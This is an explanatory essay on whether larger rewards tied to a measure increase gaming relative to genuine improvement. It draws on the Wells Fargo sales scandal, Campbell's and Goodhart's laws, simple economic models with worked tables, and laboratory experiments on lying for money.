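# Do higher stakes shift effort from genuine improvement to gaming?

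## What does it mean for stakes to shift the balance toward gaming?

Schools, hospitals, companies and governments often attach rewards or penalties to a number, such as a test score, a waiting time or a count of sales. The people responsible for that number can improve it by doing better work, or in ways that leave the work no better, such as picking easy cases or falsifying records. Social scientists have argued for half a century that such practices grow as more depends on the number. Whether they grow faster than honest effort is a separate and harder question.

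The American bank Wells Fargo is a well-documented case. Managers of its retail arm, the Community Bank, set yearly targets for the number of products (checking accounts, savings accounts, credit cards) that branches sold. They kept raising the targets until 2013, then lowered them modestly. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the board's independent directors commissioned, executives often expected only half the regions to meet their targets. Employees who fell short risked poor reviews and shaming, and some opened accounts that no customer had asked for. The bank logged 288 allegations of sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007. In the last quarter of 2013 it logged 1,469, nearly three times as many per employee, and by early 2016 the quarterly count had fallen to 958. The bank also tracked a "funding rate", the share of new accounts in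 which customers deposited more than a trivial amount. It fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then rose above 95 percent by 2016.

Misconduct rose as the goals rose and fell after they eased, but the bank also began policing it more closely around the time the goals eased. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices in late 2013, and the bank put more resources into catching offenders. The funding rate could also be manipulated. From 2010 district managers' pay depended on it, and some bankers moved a customer's money into a second account to make that account look funded. Consultants later flagged about 1.5 million accounts as possible cases. Because faked deposits raise the funding rate, its real decline to 2012 was, if anything, steeper than the recorded one. Flagged accounts became steadily rarer after the third quarter of 2013, so faking probably doesn't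 explain the rate's later recovery.

### The terms

The *measure* is the observed number that rewards or penalties depend on, here the count of products sold. The *true value* is the outcome the measure stands in for, which for a bank would be something like products that customers want and use.

*Stakes*, or incentive strength, are how much the measured party gains or loses per unit of the measure. In the first quarter of 2012, a Wells Fargo banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter. Eleven a day brought $500 and thirteen brought $800, so an extra daily sale was worth roughly $125 to $150 a quarter. But employees who admitted misconduct mostly blamed pressure from their managers and seldom mentioned the bonus. Fear of a supervisor is as much a part of the stakes as pay is, though it is much harder to measure.

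*Genuine improvement* is a rise in the measure that comes from a rise in true value. *Gaming* is any action that raises the measure without a matching rise in true value. This deliberately broad definition covers both a banker who forges a signature and one who legally persuades a customer to open a second checking account that the customer will never use.

The *gaming share* is the fraction of a gain in the measure that comes from gaming. The word "gain" matters here. Wells Fargo published a "cross-sell" figure, the average number of products per household, which stood at 6.16 at the end of 2013. The directors' consultants recalculated it without the unfunded accounts, the accounts with possibly faked deposits and the possibly unauthorized credit cards. The figure never moved by more than 0.04 in any quarter, well under 1 percent of its level. Yet for the last quarter of 2012 the bank had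 reported a rise, and on the recalculated figures there was none. Suspect accounts made up a sliver of the total and, on this reckoning, the whole of that quarter's improvement. (The reckoning is rough. Some of those accounts were surely innocent, and the consultants left in any funded account that the customer did not need.)

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the general worry comes from the American social psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who was writing about how governments can tell whether social programs, such as extra teaching for disadvantaged children, have worked. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it monitors. He counted these as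 two laws. He limited them to the United States, at least for the time being, and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

Several anecdotes describe people gaming the measures used to judge them. City governments judged police departments by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers responded by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the rates unreliable. They also undermined justice by offering lighter treatment to burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to its questions. Soviet nail factories made large nails when planners judged them by weight and small ones when planners judged them by number. In Vietnam, the American army adopted the body count as a cautious, verifiable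 estimate of enemy losses. When it began to rate battalions by the count, units went looking for bodies to count.

Campbell made a dose-response claim that the more an indicator is used, the more corrupted it becomes. His examples support this less well than the simpler claim that using an indicator corrupts it, because nearly all of them contrast an indicator in use with one not in use. He came closest to comparing levels of use with his example of Chicago, where people distrusted the vote count despite elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while the census until recently had decided very little. But the example compares two different indicators, each at its own level of use.

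He listed the American cost-of-living index among the indicators that already shaped decisions, but a few pages later he named it as one that seemed relatively immune to distortion. If he was right on both counts, how much corruption increases with use depends heavily on who produces the number and how, and for some indicators it may barely increase.

People often cite Goodhart's law as the same idea. The economist Charles Goodhart made the remark as a throwaway line at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked nominal incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. In most countries the relationship then broke down, and it broke down worst for the measure the bank had chosen. He therefore said that "any observed statistical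 regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control.

The best-known version came later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hoskin (1996) had already used nearly the same words in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*.

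Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two quantities, which can fail even if every figure for the money supply is honest, whereas Campbell's is about people who distort the number or their own work. In Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's, pressure is either present or absent, while in Campbell's it can increase gradually. (Strathern's next sentence also describes a gradual effect: the more everyone expects an upper-second degree, the less the grade distinguishes students.) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that people have stretched Goodhart's term until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably has the better claim to priority. Whoever came first, Campbell's version is the relevant one for the question of rising stakes.

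### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that higher stakes bring more gaming can mean that the amount of gaming rises, that the gaming share rises, or, most pessimistically, that true value eventually falls. Suppose a small bonus for test results raises a school's average score by 10 points, of which 2 come from gaming and 8 from learning. The government then makes the bonus much larger, and the average ends up 20 points above its level before any bonus. The table shows three ways this could happen.

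| | Gain in score | From gaming | From learning | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Large bonus, same mix | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Large bonus, worse mix | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Large bonus, less learning | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% |

With the same mix, the larger bonus doubles both gaming and learning, so an inspector who counted only cheating would miss the gain and report that the bonus had made things worse. With the worse mix, the gaming share rises from 20 to 40 percent, but pupils still learn more than they did under the small bonus. Learning drops only in the last row, from 8 points to 5, and even there pupils are better off than with no bonus. A stronger form of the pessimistic claim would be that learning falls below its level with no bonus.

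An official should judge the larger bonus by the 10 points it added. With the worse mix, gaming supplied 6 of those points and learning 4, so gaming's share of the added gain is 60 percent, above the 40 percent average. One who looks only at the average will overestimate how much learning the last increase in the bonus produced.

If scores keep rising while learning falls, gaming must both offset the fall and produce the rise, so the gaming share has to go up. But the share can also go up while learning increases at every step. Campbell's law about the number comes closest to the claim about amount, and his law about the activity leans toward the claim about true value. Neither law is about the share. Manheim and Garrabrant describe using a metric until further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", which covers two different situations. "Ineffective" means the latest gain is all gaming,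 while "harmful" means true value is falling. Economists have built formal models of when each should happen, and machine learning researchers have plotted curves in which a score keeps rising after quality has peaked.

### What evidence would count

The claim about the amount of gaming is the easiest to test. A researcher needs to count gaming at different levels of stakes while the chance of detection stays the same. At Wells Fargo the chance of detection changed, so better reporting channels could explain part of the rise in allegations, and fear of getting caught could explain part of the fall.

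To test whether gaming makes up a rising share of gains, a researcher has to split each gain into genuine improvement and gaming. Researchers usually do this with an *audit measure*, a second, unrewarded indicator of the same true value. Suppose scores on the rewarded test rise by 20 points, and scores on an unrewarded test of the same material rise by 12 on the same scale. The 8-point difference is an estimate of gaming. It is imprecise because the two tests may cover slightly different things, and because pupils who don't try on the unrewarded test will make genuine gains look like gaming. Sometimes a researcher can observe true value more directly, as when an experimenter knows the right answer and can compare it with what the participant reported.

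An audit measure is useful only while no one is rewarded for meeting it. Wells Fargo's funding rate began as a check on the quality of sales. Once the bank tied compensation to it, employees could meet it by faking deposits. The rate also became a minimum to clear. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches above 87.5 percent and warned of the opportunity cost of having every account funded.

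The number of incentive levels matters as much as the second indicator. *Dose-response evidence* means evidence from three or more levels of incentive, or from a continuous range. A gaming share is a share of a gain over some baseline, so comparing the share under a small bonus with the share under a large one requires three conditions: no bonus, a small bonus and a large bonus. Testing whether true value rises and later falls also requires at least three levels, because two points can't show a peak.

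Much of the evidence on targets compares only two levels of stakes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the countries of the United Kingdom, which shared a target of reaching 75 percent of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Only England published ratings that shamed services for missing the target, and only England met it. This is good evidence that the measure responds to stakes. But the target figures alone can't distinguish faster ambulances from manipulated response times, and two levels of stakes are too few to show the shape of the curve.

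A scandal at a single high-stakes organization is weaker evidence of such a shift, because it becomes public only when the gaming is bad. A collection of scandals will always make high stakes look terrible, since it leaves out the branches where a bigger bonus led to better service. Counting offenders also doesn't show how much effort went into gaming and how much into genuine improvement. Wells Fargo was dismissing about 1 percent of the Community Bank's staff each year for sales violations, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, took this to mean that the other 99 percent were doing their jobs properly. The directors objected that the 1 percent included only those who got caught. They were right, but a better count would still not show how much of the growth in sales was genuine.

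The more useful evidence from Wells Fargo comes from its January sales campaigns. Every January the bank set higher daily sales targets, and in every year from 2008 the funding rate for January was below that year's monthly average. This compares the same bank under two levels of pressure, year after year. Because the funding rate is a proportion, it bears on the mix of genuine sales and gaming as well as the amount of gaming. However, bankers also held back December accounts to count them in January, which blurs the comparison. And with only two levels of pressure, we can't tell whether even higher targets would have lowered quality a little further or a great deal.

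## When does theory predict a larger gaming share?

Economists study incentives with mathematical models in which a person weighs pay against effort. In the simplest model with both honest work and gaming, higher stakes increase both by the same proportion, so the gaming share doesn't change. The share rises only if the model includes a further assumption, and some natural assumptions make it fall.

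### A model in which the mix never changes

Take a banker who earns money for each product sold, as at Wells Fargo. He can put in real effort, e, by finding customers who want a product. He can also game, m, by opening accounts that nobody will use. The measure is e + m, because the bank's count doesn't distinguish the two. Each unit is worth b to him, so b is the stakes. Both activities get harder the more he does of them. Real effort costs him c_e·e²/2 and gaming costs him c_m·m²/2, where c_e and c_m set how steeply each cost climbs. He picks e and m to maximize

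b(e + m) − c_e·e²/2 − c_m·m²/2.

One more unit of real effort earns him b and costs him c_e·e, so he keeps working until the two are equal, at e = b/c_e. The same reasoning gives m = b/c_m. With no incentive he would do neither, so the whole measure counts as a gain, and the gaming share is

m/(e + m) = c_e/(c_e + c_m).

The stakes cancel out of the gaming share. If c_e = 1 and c_m = 4, the share is 20 percent whether b is 1 or 1,000. Doubling the bonus doubles both the useless accounts and the useful ones, as in the "same mix" case of the school example.

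The relative cost of gaming does change the mix. If a new computer system makes fake accounts easier to open and c_m falls from 4 to 1, the gaming share rises to 50 percent at every level of stakes.

The share stays constant because both costs grow with the square of the activity, so both activities grow in proportion to b. In general, the share rises when a 1 percent increase in stakes raises gaming by a larger percentage than it raises real effort. For example, if the cost of real effort is cubic, e³/3, then e = √b, while gaming remains b/4. The gaming share is then 33, 50 and 67 percent at stakes of 4, 16 and 64. If gaming has the cubic cost instead (4m³/3, with real effort back at e = b), the share falls from 20 to 11 to 6 percent at the same stakes. Expecting the share to rise therefore amounts to assuming that people run out of ways to do better work sooner than they run out of ways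 to cheat. That is often plausible, but it depends on the job and doesn't follow from the existence of a bonus.

### A threshold and a ceiling

The model so far has the banker gaming a little even for a tiny bonus, which seems wrong. Most people need some reason to start. They have to learn how to do it, find an accomplice or get past their own conscience. (Experimenters have tried to measure that last part, the cost of lying.) Suppose starting to game costs a fixed amount F, however much gaming follows. If the banker games at all, he still chooses m = b/c_m, which earns him b²/c_m and costs him b²/(2c_m) in effort. His net gain is b²/(2c_m), and he starts only if that covers F. The threshold is

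b = √(2·c_m·F).

With c_m = 4 and F = 2, he starts gaming at b = 4. The gaming share is zero below that point and 20 percent above it. A fixed cost therefore makes one employee's share rise only once, but the average share in a branch rises in steps if employees have different fixed costs. Suppose half the staff have F = 2 and the other, more scrupulous half have F = 18, so that they start gaming only at b = 12. The branch's gaming share is then zero below b = 4, 11 percent between 4 and 12, and 20 percent from 12 upward. A researcher who compared small and medium bonuses would see the gaming share rise and might expect it to keep rising, but in this model it never exceeds 20 percent.

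When real effort has a ceiling, the rise in the gaming share has no such limit. A branch has only so many customers who want another product, and a teacher has only so many hours. If the banker's real effort, e, cannot exceed 6, then once it reaches 6, a larger bonus can increase only gaming.

Gaming can also do damage that the measure doesn't capture. Unwanted accounts lead to fees for customers and complaints from them, and enough of these accounts can cause a scandal. Let true value be e − m²/4, so that harm grows faster than gaming. The table uses c_e = 1, c_m = 4, F = 2 and the ceiling of 6, and it assumes the banker games at b = 4, where he is indifferent between gaming and not gaming.

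| Stakes b | Real effort e | Gaming m | Measure e + m | Gaming share | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 3.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 20% | 5.44 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 33% | 3.75 |
| 24 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 50% | −3 |

The measure rises at every step, while true value peaks at b = 6 and then declines. Every unit the banker adds after b = 6 is gaming. At b = 12 customers are no better served than at b = 4, although the measure has risen from 5 to 9. At b = 24 the bank would be better off with no incentive.

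The ceiling and the damage have separate effects. Without the damage, true value would rise to 6 and stay there, so a larger bonus would waste the bank's money but hurt nobody. Without the ceiling, real effort would keep growing with b and the gaming share would stay at 20 percent. True value would still peak at b = 32, because the damage grows with the square of gaming while real effort grows only in proportion to the stakes. So true value can fall while the gaming share stays constant. In the earlier school example, falling learning always pushed the share up because any loss of learning lowered the score, whereas here the measure doesn't include the damage.

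An investigator with a good audit measure would count that damage together with the gaming. In the version without a ceiling, she would see a measure of 7.5 and a true value of 5.44 at b = 6, a shortfall of about 28 percent of the measured gain. At b = 32 she would see 40 and 16, a shortfall of 60 percent. She would conclude that gaming's share of effort had grown, although the banker was dividing his effort exactly as before. Studies that infer gaming from the gap between two indicators are open to this error whenever gaming itself does harm.

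### Penalties that grow with the stakes

Higher stakes can also bring more policing. An election officer guards ballots more closely than a teacher guards a weekly quiz. Suppose the chance that an inspector catches each unit of gaming is q·b, because the employer watches more closely when more money is involved, and that the loss on getting caught is b, because there is more to lose. The expected penalty is then q·b² per unit of gaming, and the banker's best choice becomes

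m = b(1 − qb)/c_m.

Gaming rises with the stakes until b = 1/(2q), then falls to zero at b = 1/q, where detection is certain. With q = 1/24, c_e = 1 and c_m = 4 as before, and no fixed cost or ceiling, gaming is 0.83 at b = 4, 1.13 at b = 6, 1.5 at b = 12 and zero at b = 24. The gaming share falls throughout, from 17 to 16 to 11 to 0 percent, because real effort grows in proportion to the stakes while gaming grows more slowly and then declines. Up to b = 12, higher stakes therefore produce more gaming but a smaller gaming share. If real effort again has a ceiling of 6, the share instead rises from 16 percent at b = 6 to 20 percent at b = 12, then falls to zero at b = 24.

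These results depend on enforcement growing faster than the stakes. If the chance of detection is fixed and only the loss grows with b, the expected penalty is a constant fraction of the reward, so gaming is lower but its share is again constant. If the chance and the loss are both fixed, with an expected penalty of, say, 4 per unit of gaming, then m = (b − 4)/4 for stakes above 4. The share rises from 8 percent at b = 6 to 14 percent at b = 12 and 17 percent at b = 24, because the penalty shrinks relative to the bonus. Wells Fargo in its worst years was probably closer to this case, since it raised sales goals for years before it put serious resources into catching offenders.

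### What a score reveals about a person

The example so far has used one banker to represent everyone. Real employees, pupils and borrowers differ, and people often use measures to tell them apart. Universities use them to judge which applicants are well prepared, and lenders use them to judge which borrowers will repay. *Muddled Information*, by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik (2019), examines how higher stakes affect this use of measures.

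In their model each person has two hidden traits. Her *natural action* is what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, such as the score she would get on a test that didn't count. Her *gaming ability* determines how easily she can push the action above that level. For a pupil this might be skill at taking tests, or parents who can pay for a tutor. Observers see only the final score. As the stakes rise, they learn more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

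In the leading example, as Frankel and Kartik (2020) restate it in slides for a follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a person with natural action η and gaming ability γ chooses a score x to maximize

s·η̂(x) − (x − η)²/γ.

Here s is the stakes and η̂(x) is what observers conclude about her natural action on seeing x. She gains from looking good, and she pays more the further she strays from her natural action, but a high γ makes straying cheap. In the paper behind those slides, which first appeared in 2019, Frankel and Kartik work with a linear version. If each extra point of score raises her reward by β, her best score is

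x = η + sβγ,

up to a constant that can be folded into s. Everyone adds something to her natural score, and people with more gaming ability add more.

Suppose Ana would naturally score 70 and has a gaming ability of 1, while Ben would naturally score 60 and has a gaming ability of 6. Let t stand for sβ, the strength of the incentive as the pupils feel it. Ana leads 70 to 60 at t = 0 and 71 to 66 at t = 1. They tie on 72 at t = 2, and Ben leads 84 to 74 at t = 4. Their natural scores haven't changed, but Ben now gains 20 more points from gaming than Ana does, which exceeds her 10-point natural lead.

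Observers who know about the gaming can give scores less weight, which lowers β and weakens the incentive. This reduces the effect of higher stakes but doesn't eliminate it. If natural action and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1 across pupils, and observers give scores exactly the weight their information justifies, then t satisfies t³ + t = s. Natural action then accounts for half of the variation in scores at stakes of 2, a fifth at stakes of 10 and a tenth at stakes of 30, and gaming ability accounts for the rest.

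This all depends on people differing in gaming ability. If Ana and Ben both had a gaming ability of 3, each would add 12 points at t = 4, and Ana would still lead by 10. At any stakes, an observer who knew how many points gaming added could subtract them and recover both natural scores. Equal gaming therefore doesn't change the ranking. In older signaling models, which follow Michael Spence's 1973 work on education and jobs, abler people find a high score easier to produce, so a higher score always comes from an abler person. This is no longer guaranteed when there are two hidden traits and only one visible score, because a high score can come from either trait.

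The two traits may also be related. If dishonest sellers tend to make poor products and also buy fake reviews, strong incentives can make a higher rating predict a worse product.

Stakes can rise because more people use a measure, even if no one raises a bonus. Frankel and Kartik show in their original paper that letting more observers see an action can leave the existing ones worse informed. If landlords and employers start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game them, and lenders may learn less from the scores. Campbell similarly wrote that the more an indicator is used for social decision-making, the more subject it is to corruption pressures.

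### Lost information and lost effort

In the linear version of Frankel and Kartik's model, every point above the natural action is pure gaming. The gaming share of any gain is therefore 100 percent at every level of stakes, so it does not rise with the stakes. Higher stakes do not change the pupil's knowledge, because her natural action is fixed, but they make the observer less able to pick the right pupil.

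In the banker model, by contrast, all bankers are the same, so a manager can't learn anything about them from their sales figures, but the stakes determine how much real work he gets. A bank that pays bonuses to increase useful sales should worry about lost effort, while one that uses sales figures to choose its next branch manager should worry about lost information. The same incentive can reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

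A measure can lose information even when nobody games it. Frankel and Kartik point out that their equations also fit a worker with fixed talent η whose output depends on γ, the productivity of her effort, as well as on her talent. If all her effort is honest, a larger bonus increases useful output but makes it harder to tell talent from hard work.

According to the 2020 slides, the logic reverses for an observer who cares about γ, because scores become more informative about γ as the stakes rise. Brazil's national school exam, the ENEM, provides a test. It began as a way of judging high schools and mattered little to pupils. From 2009, the country's selective federal universities began using it for admission, some immediately and others five or more years later. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) compared similar students who took the exam in states and years with low or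 high personal stakes, then followed them through college.

Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students by about 10 percent, with especially large gains at private schools whose curricula were built around test preparation. This is consistent with gaming, but scores also became better predictors of who would stay in college and graduate. The correlations rose by roughly 10 to 30 percent. Prediction improved even among students in the same college programs, so admission to better programs does not fully explain the increase. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students had only just started work. Private school students improved on a broad range of skills and tended to improve most on those that best predicted success in college.

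This evidence suggests that what looked like gaming ability included much that universities want, such as a capacity to learn new material or to work hard for a goal. Reyes and colleagues show that a muddled score can be a better score. This doesn't refute the muddled-information model, which concerns information about the natural action, not graduation. If preparing for the test also prepares students for college, much of that preparation isn't gaming by the definition used here.

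### A contest between strong and weak

*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest with both real effort, which Frankel and Kartik's model lacks, and differences between people, which the banker model lacks. Players compete for prizes that depend on how their performance ranks. Each player divides his time between creative effort, which takes expertise, and mechanistic effort, which means applying standard recipes. In a contest to build a predictive model, creative effort can mean pulling titles such as "Doctor" out of passengers' names as a clue to their age and status, and mechanistic effort can mean trying hundreds of settings until one scores well. The organizer wants creative effort but sees only performance.

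The model has three main assumptions. Creative effort yields more for abler players. Mechanistic effort yields the same for everyone, with diminishing returns. The burden of effort depends on the total, so an hour spent on one kind makes an hour of the other harder.

To isolate the effect of competition, Qiu and colleagues compare each player's effort in the contest with his effort in a world without prizes, where he still gets some benefit from good performance, such as a better reputation. A player engages in *performance manipulation* if the contest raises his mechanistic effort but not his creative effort. They prove that weak players do this and strong ones do not. The weakest players get so little return on creative effort that they make none with or without prizes, so prizes raise only their mechanistic effort. Players of middling ability increase both. The strongest players would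 use only creative effort without prizes. A steep enough contest leads them to add some mechanistic effort, but their creative effort rises too, so they don't count as manipulators.

So far this resembles Campbell's law for weak players. But Qiu and colleagues also prove that steeper prizes, with larger gaps between one rank and the next, shrink the group of manipulators. A simplified version without rivals shows why. Let creative effort a add θ·ln(1 + a) to performance, where θ is ability. Let mechanistic effort r add 2·ln(1 + r), let total effort cost (a + r)²/2, and let each point of performance be worth w. A player who uses only mechanistic effort chooses r so that r(1 + r) = 2w, which gives r = 1, 2 and 3 when w = 1, 3 and 6. His next unit of mechanistic effort then adds 2/(1 + r), or 1, 0.67 and 0.5, while his first unit of creative effort would add θ. As higher stakes raise his mechanistic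 effort, each further unit adds less, so players with lower and lower θ find some creative effort worthwhile. The table shows the mechanistic share of each player's effort.

| Value of a point w | Weak player (θ = 0.4) | Middling player (θ = 1) | Strong player (θ = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no prizes) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 82% | 1% |
| 6 | 100% | 77% | 6% |

Higher stakes reduce the middling player's gaming share, slightly increase the strong player's and leave the weak player's unchanged. These results depend on the assumption that players run out of useful recipes, whereas the banker ran out of real improvements.

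The conclusion about steeper prizes, though, covers only the number of manipulators, and those who remain manipulate more. In the example, the weak player's mechanistic effort triples as w goes from 1 to 6. The middling player's also rises, from 1 to about 2.6, but he no longer counts as a manipulator because he has started doing some creative work too. An organizer who has to read all the entries would get more routine material from every kind of player. Mechanistic effort is also hard to call gaming in some contests, because a well-tuned model may really predict better. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this for contests where the host only wants a single problem solved, and they exclude those contests.

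They are mainly interested in artificial intelligence, which in their model makes mechanistic effort more productive. When mechanistic effort becomes productive enough, everyone abandons creative effort, all players perform alike on average, and the ranking no longer reflects ability. Frankel and Kartik, by contrast, find that equal gaming ability does no harm. In *Muddled Information*, people add gaming to a natural action that stays the same, so equal additions preserve the differences between them. In the contest, both kinds of effort draw on the same limited supply, so more productive mechanistic effort displaces the creative effort that set the strong players apart.

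Qiu and colleagues compare their model with data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. They had a language model label the techniques in about 1,350 public scripts from prize contests held between 2010 and 2021. The average script used about 13 mechanistic techniques and one creative technique. Within the same contest, players Kaggle ranked as expert coders used 0.4 more creative techniques than other players and about the same number of mechanistic ones. The experts also scored 3.6 percentage points higher.

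That is only moderate support for the assumption that ability and creativity go together. When a stronger language model rechecked the techniques labeled creative, it gave 63 percent of them the same label. Only 126 of the scripts came from experts, and Kaggle awards that status partly for sharing code that other users like, so the status may favor people who write inventive code. The data are weaker evidence about manipulation, because nobody observed the same players working without prizes. They also provide no test of the claim about steeper prizes, because each comparison is between players in the same contest, who faced the same prizes.

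## Do people cheat more when more money is at stake?

Economists and psychologists have studied lying for money in laboratory experiments that randomly assign people to small or large rewards and keep everything else the same, which nobody could do at Wells Fargo or on Kaggle. When participants may suspect that someone could trace a lie to them, a larger reward usually leaves the number of liars about the same or lowers it. When nobody can expose a lie, more participants lie as the reward grows, though most still tell the truth.

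### How a die reveals lying

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) introduced the method that most of these studies use. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. In the original version, a report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs and a 6 earned nothing. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but can compare a group's reports with the results expected from a fair die.

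The arithmetic is easiest when only one number wins. Suppose 600 people roll and a 5 wins a prize. About 100 will roll a 5 and have no reason to lie. If 200 people report a 5, about 100 of the 500 losers must have lied, or 20 percent. In general, if s is the share who claim the prize, the share of losers who lied is

(6s − 1)/5.

When several numbers pay different amounts, the estimate is rougher, because someone who reports a 5 may have rolled anything.

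The known odds of the die work as an audit measure for the group. Nobody can get better at rolling dice, so all of the gain in the measure is gaming, whatever the stakes. These experiments can therefore test whether higher stakes increase the amount of gaming, but not whether they increase gaming's share of the gain.

### What people leave on the table

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They put every report on a common scale to compare dice with coins, and cents with dollars. The lowest-paying report scores −1, the highest-paying scores +1, and a group of honest people averages 0. The average would be 1 if nobody minded lying, but it was 0.234. For a die that pays $1 to $6, people took home about $4.09 on average, when honest people would have earned $3.50 and people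 who didn't mind lying would have earned $6. They gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Reports changed little as the possible gain varied from a few cents to $50, about a 500-fold difference. Abeler and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar of possible gain lowers the average report by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raises it by 0.003 in comparisons between treatments within the same study.

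These small effects are per dollar, so going from $1 to $50 would lower the average by about 0.25 on the first estimate and raise it by about 0.15 on the second. Both changes are large relative to the average of 0.234. The pooled data are convincing evidence that big prizes don't make most people lie as much as they can, but it is much less clear whether big prizes slightly increase or decrease lying.

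Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to find out why participants hold back from lying. In one, people drew from an urn and earned more for reporting a winning draw. When the experimenters raised the proportion of winning draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied to claim a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming a win is less suspicious when most draws win. In another experiment, people lied less when a computer recorded the true draw than when nobody could know it. Only two of the many explanations the researchers tested fit the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

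### Taking away the fear of exposure

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, varied both the prize and the risk of exposure in one experiment. They recruited 1,200 people at the University of California San Diego and assigned 75 to each of 16 treatments, which used four games and prizes of $1, $5, $20 and $50.

In the basic cheating game, participants rolled a die in private and won the prize if they reported a 5. In a second version, they first spent 15 minutes on dull, unpaid typing, which might make them feel entitled to cheat. In the basic "mind game", a participant silently thought of a number, rolled the die and won by reporting that the two matched. Even a hidden camera couldn't expose a lie, because only the participant knew the number. In the two-player version, if the participant reported no match, the prize went to another participant.

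The table shows the share of people who claimed the prize, which would average about 17 percent if everyone were honest. The figure in brackets is the share of losers who must have lied, calculated with the formula above.

| Game | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating game | 25% (10%) | 29% (15%) | 33% (20%) | 23% (8%) |
| Cheating game after dull task | 32% (18%) | 32% (18%) | 32% (18%) | 29% (15%) |
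| Mind game | 32% (18%) | 47% (36%) | 41% (29%) | 49% (39%) |
| Two-player mind game | 28% (14%) | 29% (15%) | 49% (39%) | 49% (39%) |

In the two cheating games, the size of the prize had no statistically significant effect on lying. At $50 in the basic game, Kajackaite and Gneezy couldn't be confident that anyone had lied. In the mind games, lying rose with the prize. The rise was uneven within each game, but in the two combined, the share of people claiming the prize went from 30 percent at $1 to 38, 45 and then 49 percent as the prize grew.

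Each group had only 75 people, so two groups with the same tendency to lie could easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance. The cheating games therefore don't rule out a moderate rise or fall in lying as the prize grows. The evidence that the two kinds of game differ is stronger. When the prize went from $1 to $50, the share of people claiming it rose by about 19 points in the combined mind games and fell by about 3 in the combined cheating games, a difference nearly three times its standard error.

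Kajackaite and Gneezy explain the contrast with a condition for lying. A person who has lost compares the prize, X, with two costs. One is her *intrinsic cost* of lying, C, the discomfort she would feel even if nobody ever found out. The other is her fear of exposure, f, which depends on the prize and on p, how likely she thinks exposure is. She lies if

X − C − γ·f(X, p) > 0,

where γ is how strongly she feels that fear. They assume that C stays the same whatever the prize, and that f grows faster than the prize does.

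Suppose lying has an intrinsic cost of $3 for Carla, and her fear, γ·f, costs her another 0.04·X² dollars. For $1 she tells the truth, because the intrinsic cost alone exceeds the prize. Her fear costs her $1 when the prize is $5 and $16 when it is $20, so in both cases lying leaves her $1 better off. For $50 her fear costs her $100, so she tells the truth. In the mind game she has nothing to fear, so she lies for any prize above $3. Her intrinsic cost works like the fixed cost that kept the banker in the earlier model from gaming for small bonuses. Her fear works like policing that grows faster than the stakes, though she only imagines the policing.

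Some researchers had proposed that lying didn't rise with the prize in other experiments because bigger lies cause more guilt. If so, lying shouldn't have risen with the prize in the mind game either, but it did. Kajackaite and Gneezy also consider whether participants in the mind game find it easier to persuade themselves that they had the right number all along. They accept that this could raise lying overall but say it can't explain why lying rises with the prize. It could, though, because people may try harder to persuade themselves when $50 depends on it.

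If fear really plays no part in the mind games, the results show how much people value honesty. In the combined data, about 16 percent of losers lied for $1, 26 percent for $5, 34 percent for $20 and 39 percent for $50. The share who lied was about 2.4 times as large for $50 as for $1, a prize 50 times larger. The other 61 percent passed up $50 they could have taken without risk. Some of them would presumably have lied for a larger prize. When Kajackaite and Gneezy asked a seminar audience of over 100 people, all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the cost.

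### Studies that find a steep rise or a fall

Other experiments have found much stronger responses to money. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, had participants act as a chief executive reporting a company's earnings. The false report always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while the true one paid between 0.3 and 1.5 francs. By Kajackaite and Gneezy's account, lying rose from 18 percent to 79 percent as it became more profitable. The gain from lying was never more than 1.2 francs, whereas even $50 had no such effect in the cheating game.

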